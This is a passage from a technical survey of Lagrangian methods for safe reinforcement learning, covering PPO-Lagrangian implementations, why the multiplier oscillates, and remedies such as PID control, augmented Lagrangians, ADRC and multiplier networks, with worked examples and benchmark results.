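Zhang and colleagues analyse the algorithm by treating clipping and repeated passes over a batch as sources of bias in the gradient of the Lagrangian. They bound how far the iterates are, on average, from a point where neither θ nor λ would move, and conclude that the method can stably reduce violations. But their bound for the constraint contains a term that grows with the largest violation any policy could have and doesn't shrink with longer training, so the theorem doesn't show that the cost approaches the limit.

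### How implementations differ

The main published versions make different choices about λ and the mixed advantage:

| Version | How λ changes | Treatment of the advantages |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO | Adam, starting from 0.001 | Divides the mixture by 1 + λ |
| OmniSafe | Step proportional to the excess cost, cut off at 0 | Can standardise each one separately |
| FSRL | PID controller | Rescales and normalises by default |
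| Wang and colleagues | Logarithm of λ, with a floor and a cap | Mixes without dividing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Step proportional to the excess cost, one λ per rule | Mixes without dividing |

(A PID controller sets λ from the present violation, its accumulated past and its rate of change.)

Such details can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) compares SafePO with OpenAI's starter agents, the code that accompanies the paper by Ray and colleagues. For PPO-Lagrangian, the ratio of average return to average cost was 0.64 with SafePO and 0.41 with the starter agents. For CPO, it was 0.56 with SafePO, 0.27 with the starter agents and 0.17 with another library. SafePO's developers ran this comparison, and we cannot tell from a ratio whether either version met the cost limit. Still, such large gaps between versions of the same algorithm are a reason to distrust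 comparisons between algorithms that come from different code.

One possible cause is whether observations are normalised. SafePO's developers found that normalising them consistently gave better results, while normalising rewards sometimes made results worse. OpenAI's starter agents normalise neither, according to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a third-party summary of the code. *OmniSafe* reports that the library's developers checked their algorithms against the results in the original papers.

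### Recent uses in robots and power grids

In the underwater experiments of Wang and colleagues, λ rose in the first part of training while the vehicles used too much power, then fell and settled, as it should in theory. However, the paper does not give the power limits, so a reader cannot check whether the vehicles kept to them.

Zhang and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with plain PPO on a navigation task in which a robot moves between coloured zones. PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 23.2 and hit walls at a rate of 6.0%, while PPO earned 18.0 and hit walls at a rate of 3.7%. An active penalty at the end of training cannot explain this difference, because the reported λ for PPO-Lagrangian was 0.00, which makes the mixed advantage equal to the reward advantage. The difference may come from earlier in training, from other details of the code or from chance, since each method had only three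 training runs.

Power grids provide a larger test with mixed results. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, trained agents on simulated grid-operation tasks. In the transmission task, the agent decides which of 54 generators to run and how much each should produce. One cost counts overloaded lines and another counts shortfalls in reserve capacity, both with a limit of zero. The comparison includes two simple rules, one that starts the cheapest generators first and one that keeps every generator on:

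| Controller | Operating cost per day | Overload rate | Reserve-shortfall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58 million | 36% | 7% |
| Cheapest first | £2.89 million | 12% | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50 million | 6% | 0% |
| All on | £4.34 million | 3% | 0% |

PPO-Lagrangian eliminated the reserve shortfalls and most of the overloads, at more than twice the operating cost of plain PPO. Even keeping every generator on did not meet the overload limit. A limit of zero also prevents the standard update from ever lowering λ, because no batch can have a negative cost. PPO-Lagrangian's policy learning rate was only a sixth of plain PPO's, which complicates the comparison between them.

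On a smaller distribution network, PPO-Lagrangian had higher energy losses and more voltage violations than plain PPO. The agent shifts or cuts flexible electricity demand to reduce energy losses while keeping voltages within a safe band. The network lost 2.41 MWh per day with PPO-Lagrangian and 1.94 MWh with PPO, and it had 0.017 voltage violations per step compared with 0.0003. Pan and colleagues' explanation is that violations soon became too rare to give the λ update much signal, and the policy settled into cautious behaviour that still broke the limit more often. The two methods also used different neural network designs, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, because Sauté PPO, a constrained method that shows the agent its remaining cost allowance, used the same design as PPO-Lagrangian and had almost the same energy losses as plain PPO.

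These experiments also qualify the claim by Wang and colleagues that a constraint makes tuning unnecessary. Pan and colleagues used a learning rate for λ of 0.005 on the transmission task and 0.00002 on the distribution task, a 250-fold difference. A designer may therefore have to tune this rate instead of a penalty weight.

A fixed penalty even outperformed the Lagrangian method in a third task, where twelve agents control batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads. Agents trained with a preset penalty on voltage violations reduced energy losses by 3.8% compared with leaving the devices idle. The Lagrangian agents, trained with one λ for three different costs, had losses that did not differ significantly from those with idle devices. In a stress test with a narrower safe voltage band, they had 7.9 steps with violations per episode, compared with 4.9 for the fixed-penalty agents.

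## Why the multiplier oscillates and how to recognise it

PPO-Lagrangian changes λ in proportion to the current violation, so λ is a running total of past violations. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the cost is already falling. λ peaks when the cost gets back to the limit, and by then it is higher than needed to hold the cost there. The cost therefore keeps falling until λ has come down, but λ continues to fall while the cost is below the limit. λ ends up too low, and the cost rises past the limit again.

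λ can also fall much more slowly than it rises. A Safety Gym episode can have a cost of up to 1,000, against a limit of 25. With a learning rate of 0.01, λ can rise by as much as 9.75 per batch but never fall by more than 0.25, because the cost cannot go below zero. If λ is 5 too high, it needs at least 20 batches to come down.

### The update as an oscillator

John Platt and Alan Barr analysed this behaviour in 1988 for general constrained problems. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, restate their result and apply it to reinforcement learning. Let x be the policy weights, f(x) the function to minimise (the negative of the return) and g(x) the cost return minus the limit. If the steps are very small, training follows two equations:

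dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g

dλ/dt = αg

Here α is the speed of λ relative to the policy. Differentiating the first equation with respect to time brings in dλ/dt, and substituting αg for it gives

d²x/dt² + A dx/dt + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation has the same form as that of a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring, which pulls the policy back towards the limit with a force that grows as the cost moves further from it. The middle term is friction, and A is called the damping matrix. Platt and Barr showed that if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, the system converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint, though it may oscillate on the way. Their analysis treats the constraint as an equality. When the cost is also allowed to stay below the limit, λ cannot fall below 0, which cuts off part of the cycle.

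The damping matrix measures the curvature of the Lagrangian, which is not guaranteed to have the right sign when the policy is a neural network. Cheng, Yuan and Li (2026), in *How Does The Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Models?*, also attribute the instability of primal-dual methods to a nonconvex Lagrangian. Even without negative curvature, there may be no damping. When the constrained problem requires a random policy, several policies have the same Lagrangian value at the optimal λ, so the Lagrangian is flat between them.

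### One turn around the solution

The two-action example shows what happens without friction. The policy takes the risk with probability p, the cost return is 10p and the limit is 4. The solution is p = 0.4 with λ = 0.2. The slope of the Lagrangian in p is 2 − 10λ, so with both step sizes at 0.01 the updates are

p ← p + 0.01 × (2 − 10λ)

λ ← λ + 0.01 × (10p − 4)

Suppose that λ starts at exactly the right value but p starts at 0.5, and that each update uses the old value of the other variable:

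| Step | p | Cost return | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.31 |
| 32 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 0.19 |
| 47 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| 63 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 0.20 |

After 16 steps the cost return is at the limit, but λ is more than 50% above its value at the solution. After 63 steps the cost return and λ have gone once around the solution and are about 37% further from it than at the start. On the third turn λ reaches zero, and the oscillation stops growing because λ cannot go negative. From then on, the cost return swings between about 1.5 and 6.

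If the λ update uses the new p instead, the pair circles the solution in about the same number of steps but moves neither closer nor further away. The average of p over a full turn is then 0.4, although the policy never settles there. The growth in the table comes entirely from updating λ with a cost that is one step out of date.

PPO-Lagrangian implementations alternate in this way if they update λ before training the policy. If they update λ afterwards, using the cost from the same batch, both updates use old values, and the oscillation in this example grows.

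Smaller steps slow the growth of the swings but do not remove the cycle. With both step sizes at 0.001, each turn takes about 630 steps and enlarges the swings by about 3%. Adding curvature to the reward does remove the cycle. If the reward also contained the term −(p − 0.4)², which does not move the solution, the swings would shrink by about 27% per turn with the original step sizes.

The oscillator equation also predicts how λ's learning rate, α, affects the oscillation. In the example, one cycle lasts 2π / (10√α), so quadrupling α halves the period. It also halves the swings in cost if the initial error in λ is the same.

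Stooke and colleagues saw this pattern in Safety Gym, where under the plain update the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most environments. They varied the learning rate over a wide range on DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50. As the rate rose, the swings in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared, but the highest rates also reduced the return. Results from DoggoButton1, with a limit of 200, suggested why. At a rate of 0.1, the relative weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes from one batch to the next, which left few batches in which the policy could learn the task steadily. The cost curve looked good because the policy could not follow such fast changes.

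### Delay, noise and a moving target

The example assumes an exact cost return and a policy that responds at once. In training, λ changes only once per batch. Suppose each batch has 30 episodes of 1,000 steps, the cost return is 15 above the limit and the learning rate is 0.01, so λ rises by 0.15 per batch. If λ is at 0.5 and must reach 2.0, the rise takes 10 batches, or 300,000 steps. If the excess stays at 15 throughout, the agent takes 4,500 more unsafe steps than the limit allows.

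The policy then needs time to respond to the new λ. Clipping removes the incentive to reduce an action's probability by more than a fifth in one batch, so lowering the chance of entering a hazard from 0.04 to below 0.025 takes about three batches, during which λ keeps changing. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute oscillation in the plain update and its PID-controlled variant to this kind of lag and to sensitivity to parameter settings.

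Using a single critic adds another delay. The critic predicts the combined signal r − λc, so after each change in λ its predictions still reflect the old penalty. For this reason, Stooke and colleagues used separate critics for reward and cost.

Noise makes λ drift even when the policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit. With 30 episodes per batch and a standard deviation of 40 per episode, the average cost has a standard error of about 7, which typically moves λ by 0.07 at the same learning rate. Because λ is a running total, these errors accumulate, and over 25 batches they would typically move it by about 0.37 if the policy did not respond. Since the policy does respond, these random changes can start a new cycle after an old one has died down if there is little damping.

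The right λ for the final policy is also not the right λ for a policy that is still learning. Each batch improves the policy only a little, so the policy's cost has not yet reached the level that the current λ would eventually produce. The program still adjusts λ according to the difference between this cost and the limit. Stooke and colleagues point out that λ can therefore leave its optimal value even if it starts there, as it does in the table above.

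The optimal λ also depends on the scale of the reward. If both rewards in the two-action example were ten times as large, the optimal λ would be 2 instead of 0.2, although the best policy would be the same. To get the same training behaviour, the designer would also have to multiply the learning rate of λ by ten. Stooke and colleagues confirmed this on PointGoal1, where a rate of 0.1 with tenfold rewards, 0.01 with the original rewards and 0.001 with a tenth of them led to the same learning dynamics. The balance between reward and cost can also shift considerably within a single run, so the optimal λ may change during training.

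### Why convergence proofs need a slow multiplier

Convergence proofs avoid the cycle by making λ so slow that the policy can finish adapting to each value. The standard example is reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) introduced in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. RCPO trains an actor and a single critic on r − λc and adjusts λ with the plain update. If η_λ and η_θ are the step sizes for λ and the policy, the proof has three conditions:

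- Each step size, summed over unlimited training, adds up to infinity, so the starting point cannot keep the method from reaching a solution.
- The sum of their squares is finite, so noise averages out.
- The ratio η_λ/η_θ goes to zero.

Because of the last condition, λ is practically constant from the policy's point of view. The proof first shows that the policy settles for any fixed λ, and then lets λ respond to the settled policy's constraint violation. RCPO adds a critic that learns even faster than the policy, so that its predictions settle before the policy moves. If the settled policy is the best one for each λ, the λ update is gradient descent on the dual function D(λ), which is convex and has only one variable, so λ does not cycle around its optimum.

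Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO converges to a fixed point that satisfies the constraint, assuming that an agent that only reduces the discounted cost, step by step, always ends up within the limit. They acknowledge that without such an assumption, RCPO may settle on a policy that violates the limit.

Ties between policies cause a further problem. In the two-action example, the more slowly λ changes, the closer it stays to 0.2, but the policy still switches between always and never taking the risk. The proof relies on the policy settling at a single point for each λ, which it doesn't do at λ = 0.2 because the policies tie there.

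The published experiments met the conditions only loosely. Tessler and colleagues used PPO to train six simulated robots with average motor torque limited to 25%. The learning rate was 0.0003 for the actor and 0.0000005 for λ, which is 600 times lower. To avoid oscillations, they also repeatedly multiplied the rate for λ by 1 − 10⁻⁹, but this lowers it by at most 0.1% over a million samples, so the ratio hardly changed. The critic's learning rate was half the actor's, although the critic should learn fastest according to the theory. Even so, the final torque was between 24% and 27% for five of the robots and 15% for the sixth, with three of the six slightly over the limit.

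When λ rises slowly, the agent violates the limit for longer. If λ rose by 0.015 per batch instead of 0.15, it would take 100 batches, or 3 million steps, to go from 0.5 to 2.0. With the same excess of 15 per episode, the agent would take 45,000 unsafe steps beyond its allowance. Stooke and colleagues point out more generally that proofs of this kind allow many policies to violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

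Tessler and colleagues lowered the multiplier's learning rate to avoid oscillations, whereas Stooke and colleagues found that raising it eliminated them. The two findings are compatible because updating the multiplier λ more slowly lengthens the cycle. If a full cycle takes longer than the training run, the plot shows one long overshoot and no oscillation.

### Learned multipliers compared with fixed ones

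Adjusting λ during training is hard, so a designer might ask how much it gains over a well-chosen constant. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025, substantially revised March 2026).

The revised version covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four on navigation and four on running under a speed limit. For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with λ fixed at 25 values between 0.1 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and averaged the return and cost over the last 5% of training. Plotting return against cost gives an estimate of the best return available at each level of cost. They also trained agents that learned λ, using either the plain update or one that adds a term proportional to the current violation. The cost limits were 10 and 25 on the navigation tasks and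 25 and 400 on the running tasks. Each setting had ten runs of 35 million steps, for a total of 2,480 runs across the study.

The curves of return against cost had different shapes on different tasks. Tightening the limit slightly loses much more return where the curve is steep than where it is flat. λ should equal the slope at the limit, so a λ that suits one limit may be wrong for another on the same task. Which of the two ways of updating λ performed better also depended on the limit, so a benchmark that uses only the customary limit of 25 can favour one method by accident.

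The original version used four navigation tasks and, for its main results, a single cost limit of 25. The return was highly sensitive to λ and fell once λ rose above its best value, so only values close to the best gave a high return within the limit. The best value rose with task difficulty from Circle to Goal to Button but fell on Push, the hardest of the four, so a designer could not have guessed it from the difficulty.

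With the plain update, the learned λ matched the return and cost of the best fixed λ on Circle and Goal, and earned a higher return on Button and Push. The higher return is less surprising given that Spoor and colleagues picked the best fixed λ from a list of trial values, so it may not have been optimal, and that training on Push had not fully converged. The learned λ also started at 0.001, so the agent first learned to earn reward and only later reduced its cost, whereas the agent with the fixed λ was more cautious throughout. The early freedom under the learned λ may have helped the agent learn the harder tasks, though with more violations during training.

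The original version also compared how steady the two updates were. It reports the best return at any point where the cost was within the limit, and how often the cost exceeded the limit after first reaching it:

| Task | Plain update: best return | Plain update: time over limit | With proportional term: best return | With proportional term: time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 47.0 | 44.7% | 47.8 | 17.3% |
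| Goal | 18.8 | 47.3% | never reached limit | never reached limit |
| Button | 5.2 | 24.4% | 4.2 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.0 | 20.8% | 3.6 | 2.2% |

With the plain update, λ oscillated visibly on these tasks. On Circle and Goal, the cost was over the limit almost half the time. A policy oscillating around the solution would be expected to produce this, but noise around the limit would produce a similar figure. The proportional term made λ much steadier, but the cost still fluctuated near the limit.

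The comparison does not isolate the effect of the proportional term, because the two updates also accumulated violations at different rates. The plain update used a learning rate of 0.035, while the version with the proportional term used a rate of 0.0001 for accumulated violations. The slower accumulation could explain some of the steadiness, and perhaps also the failure to reach the limit on Goal.

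The revision adds tasks and limits, and its training curves start λ at 1.0, higher than in the original. It also includes runs that balance the scales of reward and cost, the lack of which the original listed as a major gap. The original reported an almost straight line between return and cost, much like the two-action example, where a single λ is right for every limit along the line and a small error in λ can move the policy a long way. The revision shows curves whose slope varies. Its more cautious conclusion about update rules should replace the original's suggestion that a learned λ does at least as well as the best fixed one.

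### Reading the plots

A designer can recognise most problems with λ by plotting the cost, λ and the return of each run against training steps:

| Problem | Cost | λ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Crosses the limit repeatedly | Rises and falls, peaking after the cost | Rises and falls with the cost |
| Stuck multiplier | Stays above the limit | Hardly changes | Stays high |
| Infeasible limit | Levels off above the limit | Keeps climbing | Falls towards zero |
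| Collapsed policy | Stays near zero | Falls slowly | Stays near zero |

In an oscillation, λ lags behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues show a clear case on DoggoButton1 that lasts throughout training. The lag alone does not prove a real cycle, because λ is a running total of the cost's excess over the limit. It therefore peaks as the measured cost falls through the limit, even if the cost is pure noise. A real cycle has a fairly regular period of many batches, and its swings in cost are well above the standard error, which was about 7 in the example with 30 episodes. If doubt remains, the designer can quadruple λ's learning rate, which should roughly halve the period if the cycle is real.

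Averaging over runs can hide the oscillation. Ten runs that oscillate out of step have a fairly flat average, and smoothing flattens it further, so the designer should look at each run separately.

To diagnose a stuck multiplier, one can compare the change in λ with the recorded excess costs. With the plain update, the change over 50 batches should equal the learning rate times the sum of the 50 excesses, unless λ has reached its floor or cap. If the two agree, the learning rate is too low for the units of the cost. If they do not, the program may be comparing a discounted cost with an undiscounted limit, or using a smooth parameterisation under which λ hardly moves from a low starting value. If λ is exactly at its cap, the cap may be too low to enforce the limit. A λ that stays at zero is harmless if the cost is below the limit, since the constraint then has no effect on the best policy.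 But if the cost is also exactly zero from the first batch, when the agent is still acting almost at random, the program may not be recording it.

When the limit is infeasible, λ rises until the reward hardly influences the policy. If the cost exceeds the limit by a steady amount, the plain update makes λ rise in a straight line. Limits close to zero are often the cause. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, observe that with such limits the agent often either fails to improve or still exceeds the limit. They explain that a limit on the whole episode is easy to break over thousands of steps, and that the agent can hardly tell which actions caused the violation.

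A limit can be feasible even if the agent persistently violates it. On the Goal task, Spoor and colleagues' agents reached the limit with one update rule but not with the other. Training an agent to minimise cost alone tests feasibility more directly. If its cost falls below the limit, the limit is achievable and the problem is in the training of λ or the policy. If it doesn't, the designer should relax the limit or change the task before adjusting λ again.

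A collapsed policy is easy to mistake for success because its cost is well within the limit. Typically, a robot has learned to stand still after a period of very high λ. Its cost is zero, so with a limit of 25 and a learning rate of 0.01, λ falls by 0.25 per batch. If the return recovers once λ is low again, the run was in a long trough of an oscillation. If the return stays low, the policy has probably lost the randomness it needs to find the reward again, and lowering λ further will not help.

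## Stabilising the multiplier

The plain update makes λ oscillate because λ depends only on the running total of past violations. Most remedies add a term for the current violation to either λ or the policy's objective. Others adjust the policy's step size or change the problem slightly so that it has a single solution.

### PID control of λ

Engineers use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers to hold a measured quantity, such as an oven's temperature, at a target. Stooke and colleagues treat the cost return as the measured quantity, the limit as the target and λ as the controller's output. Seen this way, the plain update is a controller with only an integral term. They add the other two:

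- The integral term is the running total of violations. Without it, λ would fall to zero whenever the cost reached the limit, so the cost would settle above the limit.
- The proportional term follows the current violation. It raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls, before the running total catches up.
- The derivative term responds to a rise in cost, even below the limit, so it can act before a violation happens.

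After each batch, the program computes

Δ = Ĵ_c − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, Ĵ_c − previous Ĵ_c)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains, and setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the plain update. The floor on I prevents a long safe period from offsetting later violations. The floor on D makes the derivative term resist increases in cost without slowing decreases.

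Suppose the limit is 25, K_P and K_D are 0.02, K_I is 0.01 and I is 50. The cost has just fallen from 45 to 40. Then Δ is 15, I becomes 65 and D is 0, so λ is 0.30 + 0.65 = 0.95. The plain update would give 0.65. If the cost drops to 15 in the next batch, λ becomes −0.20 + 0.55 = 0.35, while the plain update would give 0.55.

Noise in a batch's average cost feeds directly into the proportional and derivative terms, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both with moving averages. At each iteration, the proportional term's average keeps 95% of its old value and the derivative term's keeps 90%. The derivative term also compares the cost with its value 15 iterations earlier rather than at the previous iteration. Keeping 95% reduces noise that is independent between batches to about a sixth of its original size, but it delays the signal by about 19 batches, or 250,000 steps at their batch size.

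The oscillator equation shows why the proportional term helps. A proportional term of strength β changes the damping matrix from A to A + β∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only add damping, and it does so in the direction that changes the cost. The derivative term acts more like extra mass. It weakens both the damping and the pull towards the limit, and adds a force that depends on the curvature of the cost. Stooke and colleagues warn that this makes the term predictive but possibly unstable.

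### The two-action example with a proportional term

The damping matrix is zero in the two-action example, so any friction has to come from the controller. Let u = p − 0.4 and v = λ − 0.2 be the distances from the solution. A policy step changes u by −0.1v, which changes the cost by −v. The proportional term therefore adds −K_P v to λ, and the two updates become

u ← u − 0.1v

v ← (1 − K_P) v + 10 K_I u

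where both right-hand sides use the old values. The determinant of this pair of equations is 1 − K_P + K_I. While the pair spirals around the solution, its distance from the solution changes on average by the square root of the determinant at each step. The spiral therefore shrinks only if K_P is larger than K_I. With K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, the determinant is 1.01, which gives the growing spiral seen earlier. With K_P = 0.02 it is 0.99, and each turn shrinks the swings by 27%:

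| Step | Cost return, plain update | Cost return, K_P = 0.02 | λ, K_P = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.19 |
| 47 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.12 |
| 63 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.20 |

This condition depends on delay, but not on the policy's step size or on how steeply the cost rises with p. If the program updates λ before the policy, using the current cost, any positive K_P makes the spiral shrink. If λ responds to costs that are m batches old and both gains are small, K_P must be more than about m times K_I. Real training has longer delays than the example, so it needs a larger ratio of K_P to K_I.

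### Results in Safety Gym and in other groups' tests

Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term on PointGoal1 (cost limit 25), CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2 (50 each), and DoggoButton1 (200). They varied K_I widely and set K_P to 0, 0.25 or 1, with four runs per setting. They scored safety by summing the cost above the limit over all iterations, so that safe batches could not offset unsafe ones.

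The proportional term lowered this total on all four tasks for values of K_I up to about 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated. On DoggoGoal2, the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1, so the designer could choose K_I from a thousandfold range.

One test of the derivative term raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With the derivative term, the cost climbed towards the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. A slower climb is useful when people monitoring the system may need time to step in.

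Other groups have since tested PID control, with less consistent results. Spoor and colleagues found that it needs careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the ADRC method described below, measured how often the cost exceeded the limit during training. With PPO, PID control lowered this rate from 68% to 62% on CarPush and from 81% to 72% on RacecarGoal. With the off-policy method DDPG on RacecarGoal, it made almost no difference: the rate was 71% without PID control and 72% with it.

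Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, combined PID control with SAC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. PID control removed some fluctuations but often lowered return, and the agent became too cautious on the Button tasks. Both groups were comparing PID control with their own methods, so they had less reason to tune it well. Together, the tests support the claim that PID control reduces oscillation, but not that it does so without lowering return.

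### Making λ independent of the reward's scale

Because the optimal λ scales with the reward, the gains normally have to as well. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient:

policy gradient = (∇J_r − λβ∇J_c) / (1 + λ), with β = ‖∇J_r‖ / ‖∇J_c‖

Here β is the ratio of the lengths of the two gradients. At λ = 1, reward and cost influence the policy equally whatever their units, so 1 is a natural starting value. They tested this on PointGoal1 with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, using the same gains throughout. The three training curves differed greatly without the rescaling but were almost identical with it.

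The drawback is that λ no longer measures how much reward offsets one unit of cost. Normalising the reward and cost advantages separately has the same drawback.

### Augmented Lagrangians and PPO-EAL

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the linear one. With φ = J_c − d, the policy maximises

J_r − λφ − (β/2) φ²

where β is now the strength of the penalty. The gradient of this objective weights the cost by λ + βφ. The penalty therefore responds to the current violation, much as the proportional term does, but it does so inside the policy's objective. It also adds the same friction to the damping matrix. However, as Stooke and colleagues point out, it adds a further term that depends on the curvature of the cost and can work against the friction.

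The linear penalty is still necessary. In the two-action example with λ fixed at zero, the policy settles at a violation of 0.2/β, so only an infinite β would enforce the limit exactly. At λ = 0.2, the linear penalty cancels the incentive to take more risk, which leaves the policies tied, and a quadratic penalty with a finite β can break the tie.

*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines PPO with a version that penalises only positive violations. This breaks the tie only for policies with p > 0.4. At λ = 0.2, all policies with p ≤ 0.4 still score 1.8, including p = 0.2, which earns a reward of only 1.4. The example therefore contradicts the paper's exactness theorem as stated, which says that if λ is near its optimal value and β is large enough, any feasible policy at which the objective is flat is a local solution of the original problem. The theorem omits the requirement that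 either λ is zero or the cost is exactly at the limit. The convergence theorem includes this requirement, but it assumes that training can settle only where the policy meets both the limit and this requirement, which rules out a lasting oscillation from the start.

The practical update also differs from the theory in that it squares the clipped cost advantage instead of the violation. The average cost advantage measures how much an update would raise the cost, and it is close to zero at the start of each update even if the policy is far over the limit. The squared term therefore discourages further increases in cost but does not depend on the size of the violation.

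An optional "momentum" term adds a multiple of the latest change in cost to λ. Over training, these changes sum to the current cost minus a constant, so the momentum term is equivalent to the proportional term in PID control.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robot tasks, where each limit sets how often the robot may exceed a bound on speed, position or torque. The hardest task was a four-legged robot with three limits. In the main comparison, which used one random seed, PPO-EAL met all three with and without momentum, and so did PPO-Lagrangian. Over five seeds, PPO-EAL met all three limits only once without momentum and twice with it, with one borderline case in each setting. With momentum, its average rate of excessive torque fell from 0.000084 to 0.000042, below the limit of 0.00005.

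PPO-Lagrangian passed on all four tasks by the paper's criteria. PPO-EAL's largest advantage over it was in reward on a robot-arm task, where PPO-EAL with momentum earned 33.7 and PPO-Lagrangian earned 18.7. APPO, an earlier augmented-Lagrangian method, failed to meet the limits on two of the four tasks.

The team also had a real robot arm assemble gears. Over 20 attempts, PPO-EAL succeeded 80% of the time and ordinary PPO 30%. In the successful attempts, the average peak contact force was 53 newtons with PPO, 29 with PPO-EAL and 22 with momentum added. The results show that a force limit helps, but they don't isolate the effect of the quadratic penalty, because the team didn't test PPO-Lagrangian on the arm.

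### ADRC: a moving target for the cost

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is a method from control engineering that treats everything the designer cannot model as a single disturbance, estimates it from measurements and cancels it. Zhang and colleagues use it to set λ. Their estimator, called an observer, uses recent costs to estimate how the cost would be changing without λ. Its gain ω determines how quickly the estimate adapts.

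They also replace the fixed limit with a moving target r(t), which starts at the current cost and descends smoothly to the limit. Suppose the cost starts at a steady 65, the limit is 25 and the rate of descent is 0.1 per update. The target is then about 54 after 10 updates and 27 after 50. This reduces abrupt changes in λ but allows the agent to exceed the limit early on.

With e = J_c − r as the gap between cost and target, the update is

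λ = (k_p + ωk_d) e + (k_d + ω) de/dt + ωk_p ∫e dt − d²r/dt²

If the target stays at the limit, the last term vanishes and the rest is a PID controller, so in this sense PID control is a special case of ADRC. Conversely, for a fixed ω, ADRC is a PID controller that follows a moving target. ADRC's additions to PID control are the moving target and a rule that adjusts ω automatically during training.

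Removing each addition in turn shows that both matter. These results are for PPO on RacecarGoal:

| Version | Share of training over the limit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 84% | 53.4 |
| PID | 79% | 46.4 |
| ADRC without the moving target | 65% | 36.4 |
| ADRC without the ω component | 54% | 34.7 |
| Full ADRC | 33% | 21.2 |

The abstract claims reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These figures match the comparison with PID control at a single setting in a sensitivity test on this task. In the main comparison on the same task, averaged over several runs, ADRC lowered the violation rate by about a third, from 72% to 47%, and results varied widely between runs.

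After training on a swimming robot, PPO with ADRC exceeded the limit 14% of the time, compared with 28% for PID control, at nearly the same reward.

The method's performance still depends heavily on k_p, although Zhang and colleagues present the automatic choice of ω as removing the need for trial and error. Raising k_p from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate on RacecarGoal from 20% to 70%, though every value they tried did better than their PID baseline. These results and those for PPO-EAL come from the developers of the respective methods.

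### Adapting the policy's learning rate

A larger λ makes the Lagrangian steeper, so a policy learning rate that suits a small λ may be too high for a large one. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) showed this by training PPO-Lagrangian on a driving task with λ held fixed. At λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, but at λ = 5 the lower rate was better.

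Their method therefore adapts the policy's learning rate to λ and leaves λ's own learning rate alone. Let L_r and L_c bound how fast the gradients of reward and cost can change as the policy weights move, so that L(λ) = L_r + λL_c does the same for the Lagrangian. They derive two candidate rates:

η = 1 / (2L(λ)) and η = μ / (2L(λ)²)

where μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the Lagrangian. If L_r and L_c are equal, moving from λ = 1 to λ = 5 divides the first rate by 3 and the second by 9. The best rate in the driving test only halved, although that test compared just two rates.

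When the bounds are equal, the first formula shrinks the step by the same factor as PPO-Lagrangian's division by 1 + λ. Unlike that division, a lower learning rate still shrinks the step when Adam updates the policy.

Chen and colleagues assume that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy weights, which they acknowledge is generally untrue in reinforcement learning. Their main bound applies to the best λ found during training, which may not be the last. In four simulated environments, with both PPO and DDPG, the adaptive rates did at least as well as constant ones and made training steadier. The practical version also has PID gains, which the designer still has to set.

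### Multiplier networks

A single λ weights cost equally in every state. State-wise constraints need a separate multiplier for each state, and a continuous environment has infinitely many states. *Feasible Actor-Critic* therefore trains a neural network to output the multiplier λ(s) for each state s.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues give three reasons why networks that set a multiplier for each state oscillate more than a single λ. States share the network's weights, so an overshoot at a hazard also raises the multiplier in safe states nearby. As the policy improves, it visits different states, and the network can lose the penalties it learned for hazards that the agent no longer meets. Finally, gradient ascent on the weights does not change each state's multiplier by the amount required in theory, because the change also depends on the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights.

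Their repair, called ALaM, combines an augmented Lagrangian with a different way of training the network. It first computes the multiplier that each sampled state should have:

target = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

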